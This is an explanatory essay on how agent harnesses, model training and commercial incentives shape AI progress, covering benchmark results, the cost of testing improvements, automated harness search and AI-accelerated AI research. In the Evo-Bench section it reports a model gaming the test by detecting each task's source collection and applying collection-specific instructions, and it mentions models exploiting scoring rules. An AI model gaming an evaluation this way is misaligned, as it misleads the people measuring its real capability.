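The index does not show how much of the rise came from better products, because the models and the scaffolding changed together. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety tested newer models with "stronger agent scaffolding". The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 4.2% with different scaffolding, Claude Cowork.

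The original paper tested one model, GPT-5, in two harnesses. The model completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it operated a computer through its screen. The difference is only two projects, so it could easily be due to chance.

Differences between models tested at the same time suggest that the model matters a lot. In July 2026, Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, which comes from the same company. If both had equally good harnesses, most of that gap came from the model. The same reasoning applies to Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in November. These comparisons do not show that harnesses made little difference, since a better harness could have raised every score.

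Both better harnesses and better models could have reduced the early failures. Mazeika and colleagues found corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% of the submissions they analysed and missing parts in 35.7%. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. A harness that opened each file and compared it with the instructions could easily catch many such mistakes. But evaluators judged 45.6% of submissions to be of poor quality, including drawings that looked like a child's. A harness can prompt the agent to check its drawing again, but the model must still be able to recognise what is wrong and fix it.

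Even a very high score on the index would not mean that AI could fully replace freelancers or other professionals. The index excludes projects that require talking to a client or working in a team, and the instructions contain everything needed to do the job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but consider its tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation. In METR's first trial, by contrast, much of what the developers needed to know about their projects was not in any instructions. An AI system could therefore become very good at whole freelance projects while saving much less time for someone whose work depends on years of unwritten knowledge.

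## How commercial incentives decide which improvements get made

Bölük spent about $300 on benchmarking and found an editing format that raised Gemini 3 Flash's score 5 points above Google's best attempt at the same problem. Google could easily have paid for that test. If such cheap changes can help this much, it is puzzling that a hobbyist found this one before Google did.

Competition is a reason to doubt that many large, easy improvements remain. A company that improves its product at little cost can take customers from its rivals, so every company has a reason to look for such improvements. One of them should soon find any that exist, and the others should copy it, leaving only small or difficult improvements. But this argument holds only if companies can cheaply tell whether a change helps, can try most of the promising changes, and can benefit from a change for long enough to repay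 the cost of the search.

### Why a cheap fix can be expensive to find

It often costs less to make a change than to find out whether it works. Bölük's test was unusually easy because it used short tasks and the effects were large. It took about 26,000 runs, at little more than a cent each. Now suppose that an agent completes about half of its tasks, and a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If the runs are independent, the number of runs needed for each version of the agent is about

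n = 3.92 / d²

where d is the size of the improvement. Detecting a 10-point improvement (d = 0.1) takes about 390 runs of each version, but a 3-point improvement takes about 4,400. At a dollar a run, comparing the two versions would then cost nearly $9,000, and many ideas turn out not to help. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces the number somewhat, but long tasks can cost far more than a dollar. One evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost over $17,000.

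By the same formula, a researcher with 195 runs of each version can reliably detect only improvements of about 14 points or more. This helps explain why METR (2024) got an 8-point gain from better agent software on 195 tasks that was not statistically significant. A company with millions of users can detect much smaller effects by giving different versions to different customers, which an independent developer usually can't do.

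There are also too many combinations to try. Ten yes-or-no choices about prompts, tools and memory allow 1,024 different harnesses for a single model and task. The best harness for one model often isn't the best for another, so developers can't rely on testing each choice separately. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) tested three similar models in three harnesses on 100 software repairs. GPT-5.4 came first in the plainest harness, Kimi K2.6 in one that managed the prompt better and retried failed commands, and GLM-5.1 in one that also checked the agent's work. Some of the leads were only half a point, so chance could account for much of the reordering, but a developer who had tested a single combination would still know little about the others.

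New models make old results unreliable. At an AI Engineer conference, Bill Chen and Brian Fioca of OpenAI said developers may have to adjust their prompts, tools and control software each time a better coding model appears. Instructions can even become harmful. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* tells developers to remove requests for the agent to describe its plan before it starts, because they can make Codex models stop before the work is finished. If an improvement saves a company $10,000 a month and costs $40,000 to find, it has to last more than four months to be worth finding, and some models don't stay in use that long.

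Competing companies should therefore make the big, obvious gains on popular tasks fairly quickly. They can still leave many moderate gains unexploited, and each new model creates more.

### The dispute over unused ability

In 2025, users of the forum LessWrong debated how large the unexploited gains were. Gabriel Alfour (2025), in *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, claimed that the best models had a lot of untapped ability, which he called an overhang. His main argument was that companies in a race assign their researchers to build the next model rather than to understand the current one. A company that got everything it could from each model before building the next would leave much less unused. Alfour, who had studied open models at the AI company Conjecture, also pointed out that most of what people now know GPT-3 can do was unknown when OpenAI released it.

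One commenter asked for an example of a useful task that current models failed at and that better engineering would let them do. Alfour named techniques, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, but no task. He suspected the commenter of assuming that "markets are efficient" and that somebody would already have found any real improvement. He replied that people had learned a great deal about using models in the previous three years and would learn more in the next three, even if nobody could yet say what. The commenter denied relying on markets and said the objection came from watching models fail to understand unfamiliar code or fix difficult bugs, apparently because they weren't intelligent enough.

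Alfour is surely right that people will find better techniques. But much of what people learned in those three years came from working with new models, so past progress is weak evidence about how much more they can get out of an existing one.

Another commenter thought that the overhang of unused abilities had probably shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. Reinforcement learning draws out a model's abilities on the tasks it covers, so the largest unused abilities would be in messy work where success is hard to check. Using far more inference compute might give current models the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away, but at an impractical cost.

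In METR's 2024 experiment, OpenAI's post-training helped GPT-4 far more than METR's own agent work did. A commenter in the thread argued that METR would have gained more by waiting six months for AI companies to improve their post-training, and doubted that even the best harness from three years later would have changed the results drastically. Alfour objected that building coding agents isn't METR's business, and that products like Cursor and Claude Code exist for a reason. The commenter replied that METR's agents had beaten many commercial ones on METR's tests, although some of the commercial ones were worse than a very basic agent.

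OpenAI had fuller access to the model and far more money than METR, so the comparison with waiting doesn't fairly test one kind of engineering against another. It is still the right comparison for anyone outside the big companies, because they get the improved model without doing the work. If a better model will arrive in six months anyway, an outside developer may sensibly leave a worthwhile improvement unmade, which helps solve the original puzzle.

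Evidence since then supports both sides. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when its harness kept its reasoning and summarised old material, the kind of general-purpose fix the first commenter had asked for. But METR found no advantage for Claude Code over a simple loop. Another commenter suggested asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones if people got everything possible out of them. That would be a better test than any single benchmark, but somebody would have to pay for a lot of work on models few customers still want.

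### How revenue steers the effort

Companies have the most reason to pay for the search for an improvement when many customers will use the result. An improvement that raises sales by 1% adds $10 million a year for a business with $1 billion in annual revenue, but only $10,000 for one with $1 million. If the search costs $100,000, only the larger business should pay for it.

Coding is the clearest example of an AI use that has become a large business. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) describes an IT consulting firm that paid Anthropic almost nothing in 2025 and expected to pay at least $10 million in 2026. In the LessWrong thread, a commenter guessed that Anthropic had spent at least ten times as many hours on Claude Code as anyone had spent on the harnesses for two less profitable projects: Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated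 vending business, and AI Village, in which agents operate computers to pursue open-ended goals. The commenter saw fewer basic errors in Claude Code and attributed the difference largely to the extra hours.

Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Project Vend, in which a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop. The company thought many of Claudius's mistakes came from a lack of careful prompts and easy-to-use business tools. But another commenter pointed out that models were generally worse at operating a computer through its screen than at writing code, so more errors in computer use didn't prove that it had been neglected. Screen images also use many tokens, which makes training harder. The hours are a guess as well, and all of this describes 2025. Still, it seems likely that more easy improvements remain in work that brings in little revenue than in coding, where companies have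 searched hardest.

How a company charges also affects which improvements it wants. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports in *Aftermarket Harnesses* (2026) that input makes up 86% to 98% of the tokens for five models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. Much of that input is repeated, and the harness determines whether the system can reuse earlier computation. In one study of 500 long agent sessions, such reuse cut costs by 41% to 80%. A company that sells unlimited use for a fixed fee keeps these savings, while one that charges per token passes much of them on to its customers. Anthropic sells Claude Code by subscription, and its engineers track the reuse rate, about 96% in real sessions, as closely as uptime.

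This improvement is profitable, but it doesn't make any answer better. It can make a long task cheap enough to attempt, but a benchmark that doesn't measure cost wouldn't show that practical gain.

### Improvements that anyone can copy

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that companies invest too little in new ideas when others can use them without paying. Prompts and agent loops are ideas of this kind. On 30 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published a file that let outsiders reconstruct Claude Code's source code. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the leak at more than 512,000 lines. By the time Anthropic removed the code, people had made over 40,000 copies. One developer then used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite it in Python, hoping to avoid copyright claims. According to *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, from Engineer's Codex,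 a legally careful imitation used to take two teams and months of work. The legality of the faster Codex rewrite remains unsettled.

The leak doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much, since companies were still moving their spending to Claude Code that summer. David Teece's 1986 theory helps explain why. When an innovation is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns something else that customers need and competitors can't easily reproduce. For a coding agent, that is usually the model. OpenAI gives away the Codex harness, but access to its models is separate (Bonamy and Choi, *Codex as a platform*, 2026). If the free harness brings in customers who pay for the model, OpenAI can profit from improving the harness even though everyone else can use the improvement.

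A company has reason to improve a harness for its own models and little reason to improve one for anyone else's. In Bölük's words, "No vendor will do harness optimization for competitors' models." Open-source developers can do some of this work, because people who use different models fix the failures they run into. *The Harness Hypothesis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Cursor also adapts its prompts and tools to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

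But these outsiders depend on the model's owner for access. Anthropic blocked OpenCode from using Claude through Claude Code subscriptions, saying that OpenCode had reverse-engineered a private interface. On 4 April 2026, the company stopped subscribers from using their plans with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and planned to extend the rule to all outside harnesses. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users' costs would rise by up to 50 times. In May, Anthropic allowed such use again, but with a separate monthly credit.

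Bölük saw the OpenCode block as a message to developers to use Anthropic's harness and stop building their own. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that Anthropic was short of computing power and an agent can make thousands of requests where a person would make dozens. This explains why Anthropic limited heavy use, but it doesn't explain as well why outside tools had a separate limit. Either way, the changes reduced the reward for improving an independent harness for Claude.

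Independent companies also risk having the next model replace their work. Bölük notes that Cursor fine-tuned a model with 70 billion weights just to merge draft edits into files. That is a lot to spend on something a later general-purpose model might do reliably by itself. Connecting an agent to a company's own records is a safer investment, because no new model comes with those connections or with the company's rules about who must approve a decision. Bonamy and Choi describe one such system for preparing tax returns, which reportedly cut preparation time by about a third in a pilot with 7,000 returns. OpenAI has an interest in reporting its customers' successes, but if the figure is right, the gain is substantial and no general benchmark would measure it.

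### Training a model inside its own harness

A company that owns both a model and a harness can train the model to use the harness. Gabriel Chua, an engineer at OpenAI, has written that OpenAI trains Codex models with the Codex harness, including its tools, its loop and its way of summarising old material. Willison (2026), in *How I think about Codex*, wrote that he had not seen anyone inside OpenAI acknowledge this before. OpenAI also designs the harness around the way the model plans and recovers from mistakes.

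Experiments in *AgentSpec* (2026) support training a model together with its added software. They used agents that make deliveries in a simulated environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model to choose profitable orders and avoid invalid actions, but adding a structured memory afterwards did not consistently help. A model trained with a summary of its history, updated every eight actions, worked better with added software. The model seems to need practice with a feature to use it well.

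Vaughan cites a report by The Information that Codex does better than ChatGPT at agent tasks because a single team of about 40 people builds both its model and its harness, while ChatGPT's model and product teams work separately. The explanation is plausible, but the products differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having one team.

Other results suggest that the owner's advantage is limited. Tunguz cites tests by the security company Endor Labs in which two models did better in Cursor, a competitor's harness, than in their developers' own. GPT-5.5 produced working code for 61.5% of tasks in Codex and 87.2% in Cursor, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.2% in Claude Code and 91.1% in Cursor. *Agent Harness Engineering* mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 also scored much lower in Claude Code than in a custom harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Ramp's data showed that the strongest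 models lose little outside their own harness. Joint training can make a model better with familiar tools, but the developer may not have chosen the best tools.

Being able to train a harness's behaviour into the model affects which improvements a company will pay for. Anyone can copy a good instruction from a leaked harness, but a company that trains the same behaviour into its model keeps it in the weights, which the Claude Code leak did not reveal. The company can therefore keep more of the profit from an idea that began as easily copied code. This also means some of the improvement people credit to a new model may have started as harness engineering.

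### Credit for models and advertising for harnesses

Zhang and colleagues argue that benchmarks also give researchers an incentive to work on models rather than harnesses. Leaderboards usually credit the score to the model and often don't disclose the harness. Funders and researchers then attribute progress to models, invest in models, and neglect changes that might have helped more.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports the premise that harnesses can matter more than models. Moving from the plainest harness to the most elaborate raised the three models' scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. But they deliberately chose models of similar ability, which kept the effect of changing the model small, and their plainest harness couldn't retry a failed command or shorten its history. They also have no data on how much effort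 researchers put into each kind of work, so the claim that harnesses are neglected remains an inference.

Some incentives favour harness research. A university group that cannot afford to train a frontier model can test a harness for hundreds or thousands of dollars, and there were many such studies in 2026. The argument that incentives work against harness research seems stronger for AI companies, because a high score helps them launch a model. A commenter in the LessWrong thread observed that companies advertised SWE-bench scores for new models but not for Claude Code or Cursor.

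Businesses that sell harnesses have the opposite bias, because they gain when customers believe the software around a model matters a lot. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, reported that changes to its harness alone raised a score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5%. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a harness from the appliance maker Midea, cites this result. Zhang and colleagues cite it too, and *Agent Harness Engineering* describes it as a jump from the top 30 to the top 5. A reader could easily mistake this one result for three separate findings. Zhang and colleagues add a fact that is less useful for selling LangChain's harness, which is that it scored lower when paired with a different model.

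The company that publishes the data can also have a stake in the result. Zhang and colleagues take some of their evidence from a leaderboard by Morph, which sells a code-search tool called WarpGrep. That evidence includes a gain of about 2 points from adding WarpGrep.

OpenAI promoted its open harness by citing the rise in GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Substack writer rickhigh objected that the two changes behind the rise are settings on OpenAI's paid service and aren't in the free code. The gain was real, but a developer who downloads the harness to use with another company's model shouldn't expect to get it.

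*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) found much smaller differences in accuracy. It tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the harness moved each model's success rate by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks, but the number of tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. All three were working, general-purpose harnesses, so a large gain in accuracy was unlikely. A company can still use the difference in tokens to cut costs without making the agent any more capable.

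### Whether good harnesses favour large companies

If a good harness is cheap and makes a cheap model much better, it could help small companies compete with the leading developers. In Jain's trial, extra software made the inexpensive GPT-6 Luna as reliable as GPT-6 Sol for a third less money. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reports that some developers save money by running Anthropic's harness with cheaper models from other companies, including OpenAI. Constantin adds that companies have cut their coding bills by as much as 97% with open-source harnesses, though a lower bill doesn't show that the work was equally good.

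Gundlach and colleagues consider this outcome possible but expect harnesses to concentrate the industry further. They suspect that a harness adds more to an expensive model than to a cheap one, which would increase the return on a large training run. They also expect harnesses to become more expensive to design as companies use inference compute for automatic searches and coordinate many models in one system. Finally, a company can develop its model and harness together, which a competitor could do only by training its own frontier model.

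They present all of this as speculation, and the evidence is uneven. Stronger models gained more from a complex harness when they rebuilt whole programs, but in Jain's trial Luna gained more than Sol. Design costs probably favour large companies when the remaining gains are small, because detecting small gains takes thousands of runs. The advantage from joint training looks weaker, since other companies' models have done well in Cursor.

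Cursor's difficulties suggest that a model's owner has another advantage, because it can favour its own products. Gundlach and colleagues touch on this when they compare Anthropic with Apple. Apple can favour its own apps in its App Store, and Anthropic could likewise train Claude to work best with the products it wants to succeed. Anthropic can also favour them through price, since Cursor had to buy access to Claude while competing with Claude Code. Constantin describes a consulting firm that had paid Cursor about $200,000 for 800 licences and was then asked for about $1.5 million for the same usage, although it negotiated this down to $250,000. The drug company Sanofi faced a renewal price about five times higher, and its chief digital officer said, "I get a better deal with Claude Code." Cursor had done better than Claude Code in Endor Labs' test a few months earlier, but having the better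 harness on that test did not protect it from a competitor that owned the model.

Elon Musk's SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, a harness company, for $60 billion. A harness company can evidently be worth a lot even if others can copy much of its code, though the price also covers Cursor's customers and staff. Musk's companies also develop the Grok models, so the purchase would let them train a model and a leading harness together, as OpenAI and Anthropic already can.

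## Whether a supply of cheap improvements implies continued fast progress

People who expect rapid AI progress sometimes cite how easy past improvements were. An extra sentence in a prompt, a better way to edit files and a harness that stopped discarding a model's reasoning each took little effort and brought large gains. They argue that many such changes probably remain untried, so progress should stay fast even if larger training runs become too expensive.

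A large supply of untried improvements implies continued fast progress only if developers find them quickly and the later gains aren't much smaller than the earlier ones. The gains also have to last. If the next model could have done a task without a harness, the harness only made that ability available a few months sooner.

### A higher level or a higher growth rate

Researchers often measure the pace of progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from more efficient methods. Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute grows tenfold every year and somebody finds a cheap fix that multiplies it by another 10. Effective compute immediately reaches the level it would otherwise have reached a year later, then keeps growing tenfold a year as before.

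Suppose developers find one improvement a year, each half as large as the last on a logarithmic scale. The first multiplies effective compute by 10, the second by 10^(1/2) (about 3.2), and the third by 10^(1/4) (about 1.8).

| Year | Trend alone | New fix | Trend with all fixes so far | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 times |
| 2 | 100 | 3.2 | 3,200 | 32 times |
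| 3 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 56,000 | 18 times |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1.3 | 750,000 | 13 times |

However many fixes developers find, their combined value never exceeds a factor of 10^(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 10^2, or 100, which equals two years of growth at the first-year rate. Sustaining that rate would take a new tenfold fix every year.

Even an unlimited supply of improvements might do little for growth. If successive improvements were worth 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of a factor of ten, measured on a logarithmic scale, their total would rise forever. But the first ten would together provide only about 2.9 years of growth at a factor of ten per year, and the tenth would barely change growth in the year it arrived.

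Real estimates don't separate the trend from the fixes as the example does. Ho's best guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year includes post-training and better data, so it already includes many such fixes. A steady supply of similar ones would therefore keep progress at its present rate, and progress would slow if the supply ran out. To speed it up, developers would need to find larger improvements or find them more often.

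### Why new models bring new fixes

The number of improvements available for one model is a poor guide to the number available for the next. Chain-of-thought prompting helped large models but did nothing for small ones. Few people needed to compact an agent's history until agents could work long enough to fill the context limit. In Hu and colleagues' tests of rebuilding whole programs, only the newest models consistently benefited from a complex harness. Developers could make every worthwhile change to today's models and still find many more to make when a better model arrives.

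But this kind of renewal doesn't necessarily raise the growth rate. Suppose models' effective compute grows tenfold a year, and the best harness always makes a model as good as one with ten times its effective compute. Next year's model no longer needs the old harness and gains another factor of ten from a new one. The model with its harness is always a year ahead of the bare model, but both improve tenfold a year.

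The gains accumulate only if the next model keeps the benefit of the old harness and then gets a further benefit from the new one. Training makes this possible, because a harness can help a model solve problems it would otherwise fail, and developers can train the next model on those solutions. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe changes to the software as faster and easier to reverse, and changes to the weights as slower but more lasting. A developer can therefore find out what works by changing the software, then train the model to keep the improvement.

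Cheap engineering improvements can also help pay for more compute. Benjamin Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue gives AI companies more to spend on it. Excluding Google's Gemini, he puts leading companies' revenue growth at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in the part of 2026 he covers. A coding agent that customers pay for can therefore help fund the next training run, even if its engineering is soon obsolete.

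Those revenue figures also show how growth in a total can accelerate even if none of its parts grow any faster than before. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total did. This source of acceleration disappears once Anthropic makes up most of the total.

### AI systems that search for improvements

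The supply might also last longer if AI systems search for the improvements. Weng expects self-improvement to begin with the harness, the software that helps a model work, because a model is unlikely to start by rewriting its own weights. She expects good harnesses to then let models research how to train better models. Those models would eventually absorb many of the harness improvements, but the connection to outside tools and information would remain.

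One of her examples, the Self-Taught Optimizer, shows how an improvement can apply to itself. It starts with a short program that asks a language model to improve a solution and uses a score to judge the result. The researchers then gave this program its own code to improve. Later versions did better on the test tasks when the model was GPT-4, but got worse when it was GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, a weaker open model. Automated search therefore depends on progress in models, because the model has to be good enough to make useful changes.

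Another system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps a collection of coding agents, has them edit their own software, and retains the versions that score well. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, it raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 20% to 50%. That is a large gain from software alone, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next model in the series, scored 52.8% in the simple mini-SWE-agent harness. The experiments differed in their details, but this rough comparison suggests that the search improved performance about as much as one new model generation did.

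*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well nine models could do this work. Each model started with the same harness, which could do little except run typed commands, and rewrote it over up to 20 rounds. A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used every version of the harness, so differences in the final scores came from the rewriting. The models could test their changes on 160 tasks. The researchers then scored the finished harnesses on 448 other tasks, which covered web research, office work and general agent jobs.

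| Harness used by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Rewritten by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Built by people, one for each domain | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

All nine models improved the overall score, and the largest gain, 16.6 points, brought the harness close to the human-built ones. About four-fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from search tasks, where the starting harness had no web tools and the model wrote some. Adding missing tools is valuable, but it can be done only once. On office work, where the starting harness was already fairly good, no model gained more than 3.3 points.

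Progress within each run also slowed. Models tended to find good designs early and then make harmful changes. Seven of the nine stopped before using all 20 rounds, often because they proposed invalid code or got stuck in repetitive reasoning. Still, both models that Huang and colleagues tested with different time limits did better with 48 hours than with 24.

The costs follow a similar curve. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 9.4 points for less than a dollar in fees for the model doing the rewriting, GLM-5.2 gained 13.8 points for under $40, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 16.6 points for more than $500. The first improvements were much cheaper than the last few points, although these are different models, so the figures don't show what any one of them would gain from spending more.

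Huang and colleagues describe the harnesses as transferable between models. But in the experiment behind this claim, they appear to have repeated the search for each new model, which tests whether the search method transfers, not whether a finished harness does. When GLM-5.2 rewrote the harness, scores rose by 15.3 points for a small Qwen model, 13.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 10.4 for GLM-5.2 itself. Models with higher starting scores gained less. The decline was steeper when Qwen3.7-Max did the rewriting, with gains falling from 14.0 points to 4.7.

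The benchmark probably overstates what such a search would achieve on ordinary work. The researchers chose tasks whose scores had varied with harness quality in earlier trials, and they ran each experiment once. The test tasks also came from the same five collections as the practice tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol took advantage of this by writing code that recognised which collection an office task came from and applied instructions specific to that collection.

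Other studies of automated search also found gains that depend on the starting point. In *Raven* (2026), a search improved scores on unseen tasks from seven benchmarks by up to 15.4 points, a more encouraging result than Lehmann and Vahdati's on unseen games. *HarnessX* (2026) reports the largest gains for weaker, smaller agents, and *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites a finding that the strongest models gain less from harness updates than mid-tier ones. That paper's method allows fewer new lines of code each round.

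Changes to a harness can also undo earlier progress. In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), they lowered performance by as much as 34.7% on things agents could already do. Developers can reject a version that does this, but only if they keep testing the old abilities.

Weng thinks weak evaluation is one of the main obstacles. Automated search works well for speeding up chip software or scheduling jobs in a data centre, because a computer can measure the result. It is harder to score the choice of a research question, or the effect of a change on a large software project years later. Searches also tend to settle on variants of one successful design, and a model may learn to exploit the scoring rule. In one study she cites, researchers chose four ideas for AI systems to turn into papers, and the systems completed only one.

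The problem of telling which changes to keep is older than language models. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a 1980s program that could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on a person who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. Current models are far better at proposing changes, but they still need a reliable way to choose among them.

Automation can also use up a limited supply of improvements sooner. If a model takes two days to find most of the improvements that engineers would have found in a year, progress is very fast for those two days. After that, the pace depends on what else the improved system can find.

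### How much AI speeds up AI companies

A better harness for AI research can raise the growth rate of AI capability because it helps researchers find every later improvement sooner, whereas a better harness for booking travel improves only one product. This is the strongest reason to think that easy engineering improvements could have a lasting effect on the pace of progress.

The most detailed outside study of this effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, on an index that combines benchmark results.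 Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

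One year of faster progress could still be a one-time rise. In the table above, a single tenfold fix also produces two years of progress in the first year, and growth then falls back. METR argues that the acceleration will last because AI assistance, which causes it, should continue and improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is evidence against the supply of improvements running out early, at least at one company and over the next year.

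The assessment can't show how much of the progress came from incremental engineering, because a higher benchmark score could reflect a new training method, better data or many small fixes. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Details of which changes had worked could also help them, so the removed material may include the best evidence on this question.

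Cotra's concern in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) is what happens if the acceleration compounds. She says a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

Suppose equal steps of progress each double the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months. The second then takes 6 months, the third takes 3, and any number of steps fit into two years. But if each step also requires twice as much research as the last, the two effects cancel and every step takes 12 months. If the required research more than doubles, progress slows even though AI is doing more of the work. The argument therefore depends on whether AI research speeds up faster than new improvements get harder to find.

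OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding in 79% of checks on training runs but failing in 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

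Watching training runs for faults and improving inference software are both incremental engineering. The first is tedious but necessary, and agents already do it fairly well. Better inference software can make every answer cheaper, which matters a great deal when a harness calls a model hundreds of times, but OpenAI's agents are still bad at improving it. AI is therefore not yet speeding up all unglamorous engineering equally.

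Completing more tasks also doesn't speed up research by the same amount. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster, the project finishes only about 1.6 times as fast, because coding now takes 4% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but that the company did not expect overall progress to keep up with those measures. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

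Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress as of October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually strong result of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment.

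In an interview published in late November and reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the recent gains. There may have been a real change over a few weeks in which Google released several models, or he may have been counting more things as help. An interview is weaker evidence than the October measurements, and those indicate that a company can automate most of its coding without making its models improve any faster.

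### Smaller gains and dependence on compute

Smaller improvements are harder to find, partly because developers need more tests to detect them. By the formula given earlier, halving the size of a gain quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, so a 2.5-point gain takes about 6,270 runs of each version. Because the gain is also half as large, each point of improvement takes eight times as many runs to confirm. Cheaper models and automated testing can offset this for a while.

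Improvements sometimes seem to be running out only because scores are near a benchmark's maximum. Several systems now score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so a harness can't raise their scores much, though it might still help on harder games. A slowdown on one test is better evidence that improvements are running out if it also appears on new, harder tests.

A more serious problem is that many efficiency gains may depend on growing compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that scale-dependent inventions produced most of the efficiency gain in pretraining, better methods are a poor substitute for larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of their figures to calculate that training became about 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the compute budgets developers actually used. Had budgets stayed at 10^18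 operations, the gain would have been only about 155 times.

Over eight years, these totals amount to efficiency growth of about 3.5 times a year with rising compute and 1.9 times a year without it. Even the slower growth comes almost entirely from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. The many smaller changes alone would have produced very little growth at that scale.

The true dependence on compute could be even greater. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts designs with at most a twofold saving, regardless of scale. Forethought cites later estimates of 7 and 20 times, both from studies in which the saving rises with compute. By contrast, another study it cites found that filtering the training data helps small models but becomes harmful with enough compute. A developer who finds an improvement in a small experiment therefore can't assume it will help a frontier model.

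Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of harnesses or post-training, so this evidence doesn't settle what would happen to either. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning for reasoning probably also works better at larger scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, but it admits that the evidence is not conclusive. Harness engineers could keep improving the software around existing models if training budgets stopped growing, though they would no longer get the new opportunities that stronger models bring.

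However, scale dependence doesn't always imply slower progress. Larger training runs may make new kinds of improvement possible, or make an existing one so effective that researchers easily notice it. Forethought therefore thinks that past rates are a weak guide to how many improvements will be available at much higher levels of compute. If developers stopped increasing compute after reaching such a level, they might still have many untried methods to test.

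### Small improvements in rayon plants

Industrial history offers some evidence that small changes matter. In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), the economist Samuel Hollander studied how the chemical company DuPont reduced the cost of making rayon, an artificial fibre made from plant cellulose. He found that minor technical changes together accounted for much of the saving.

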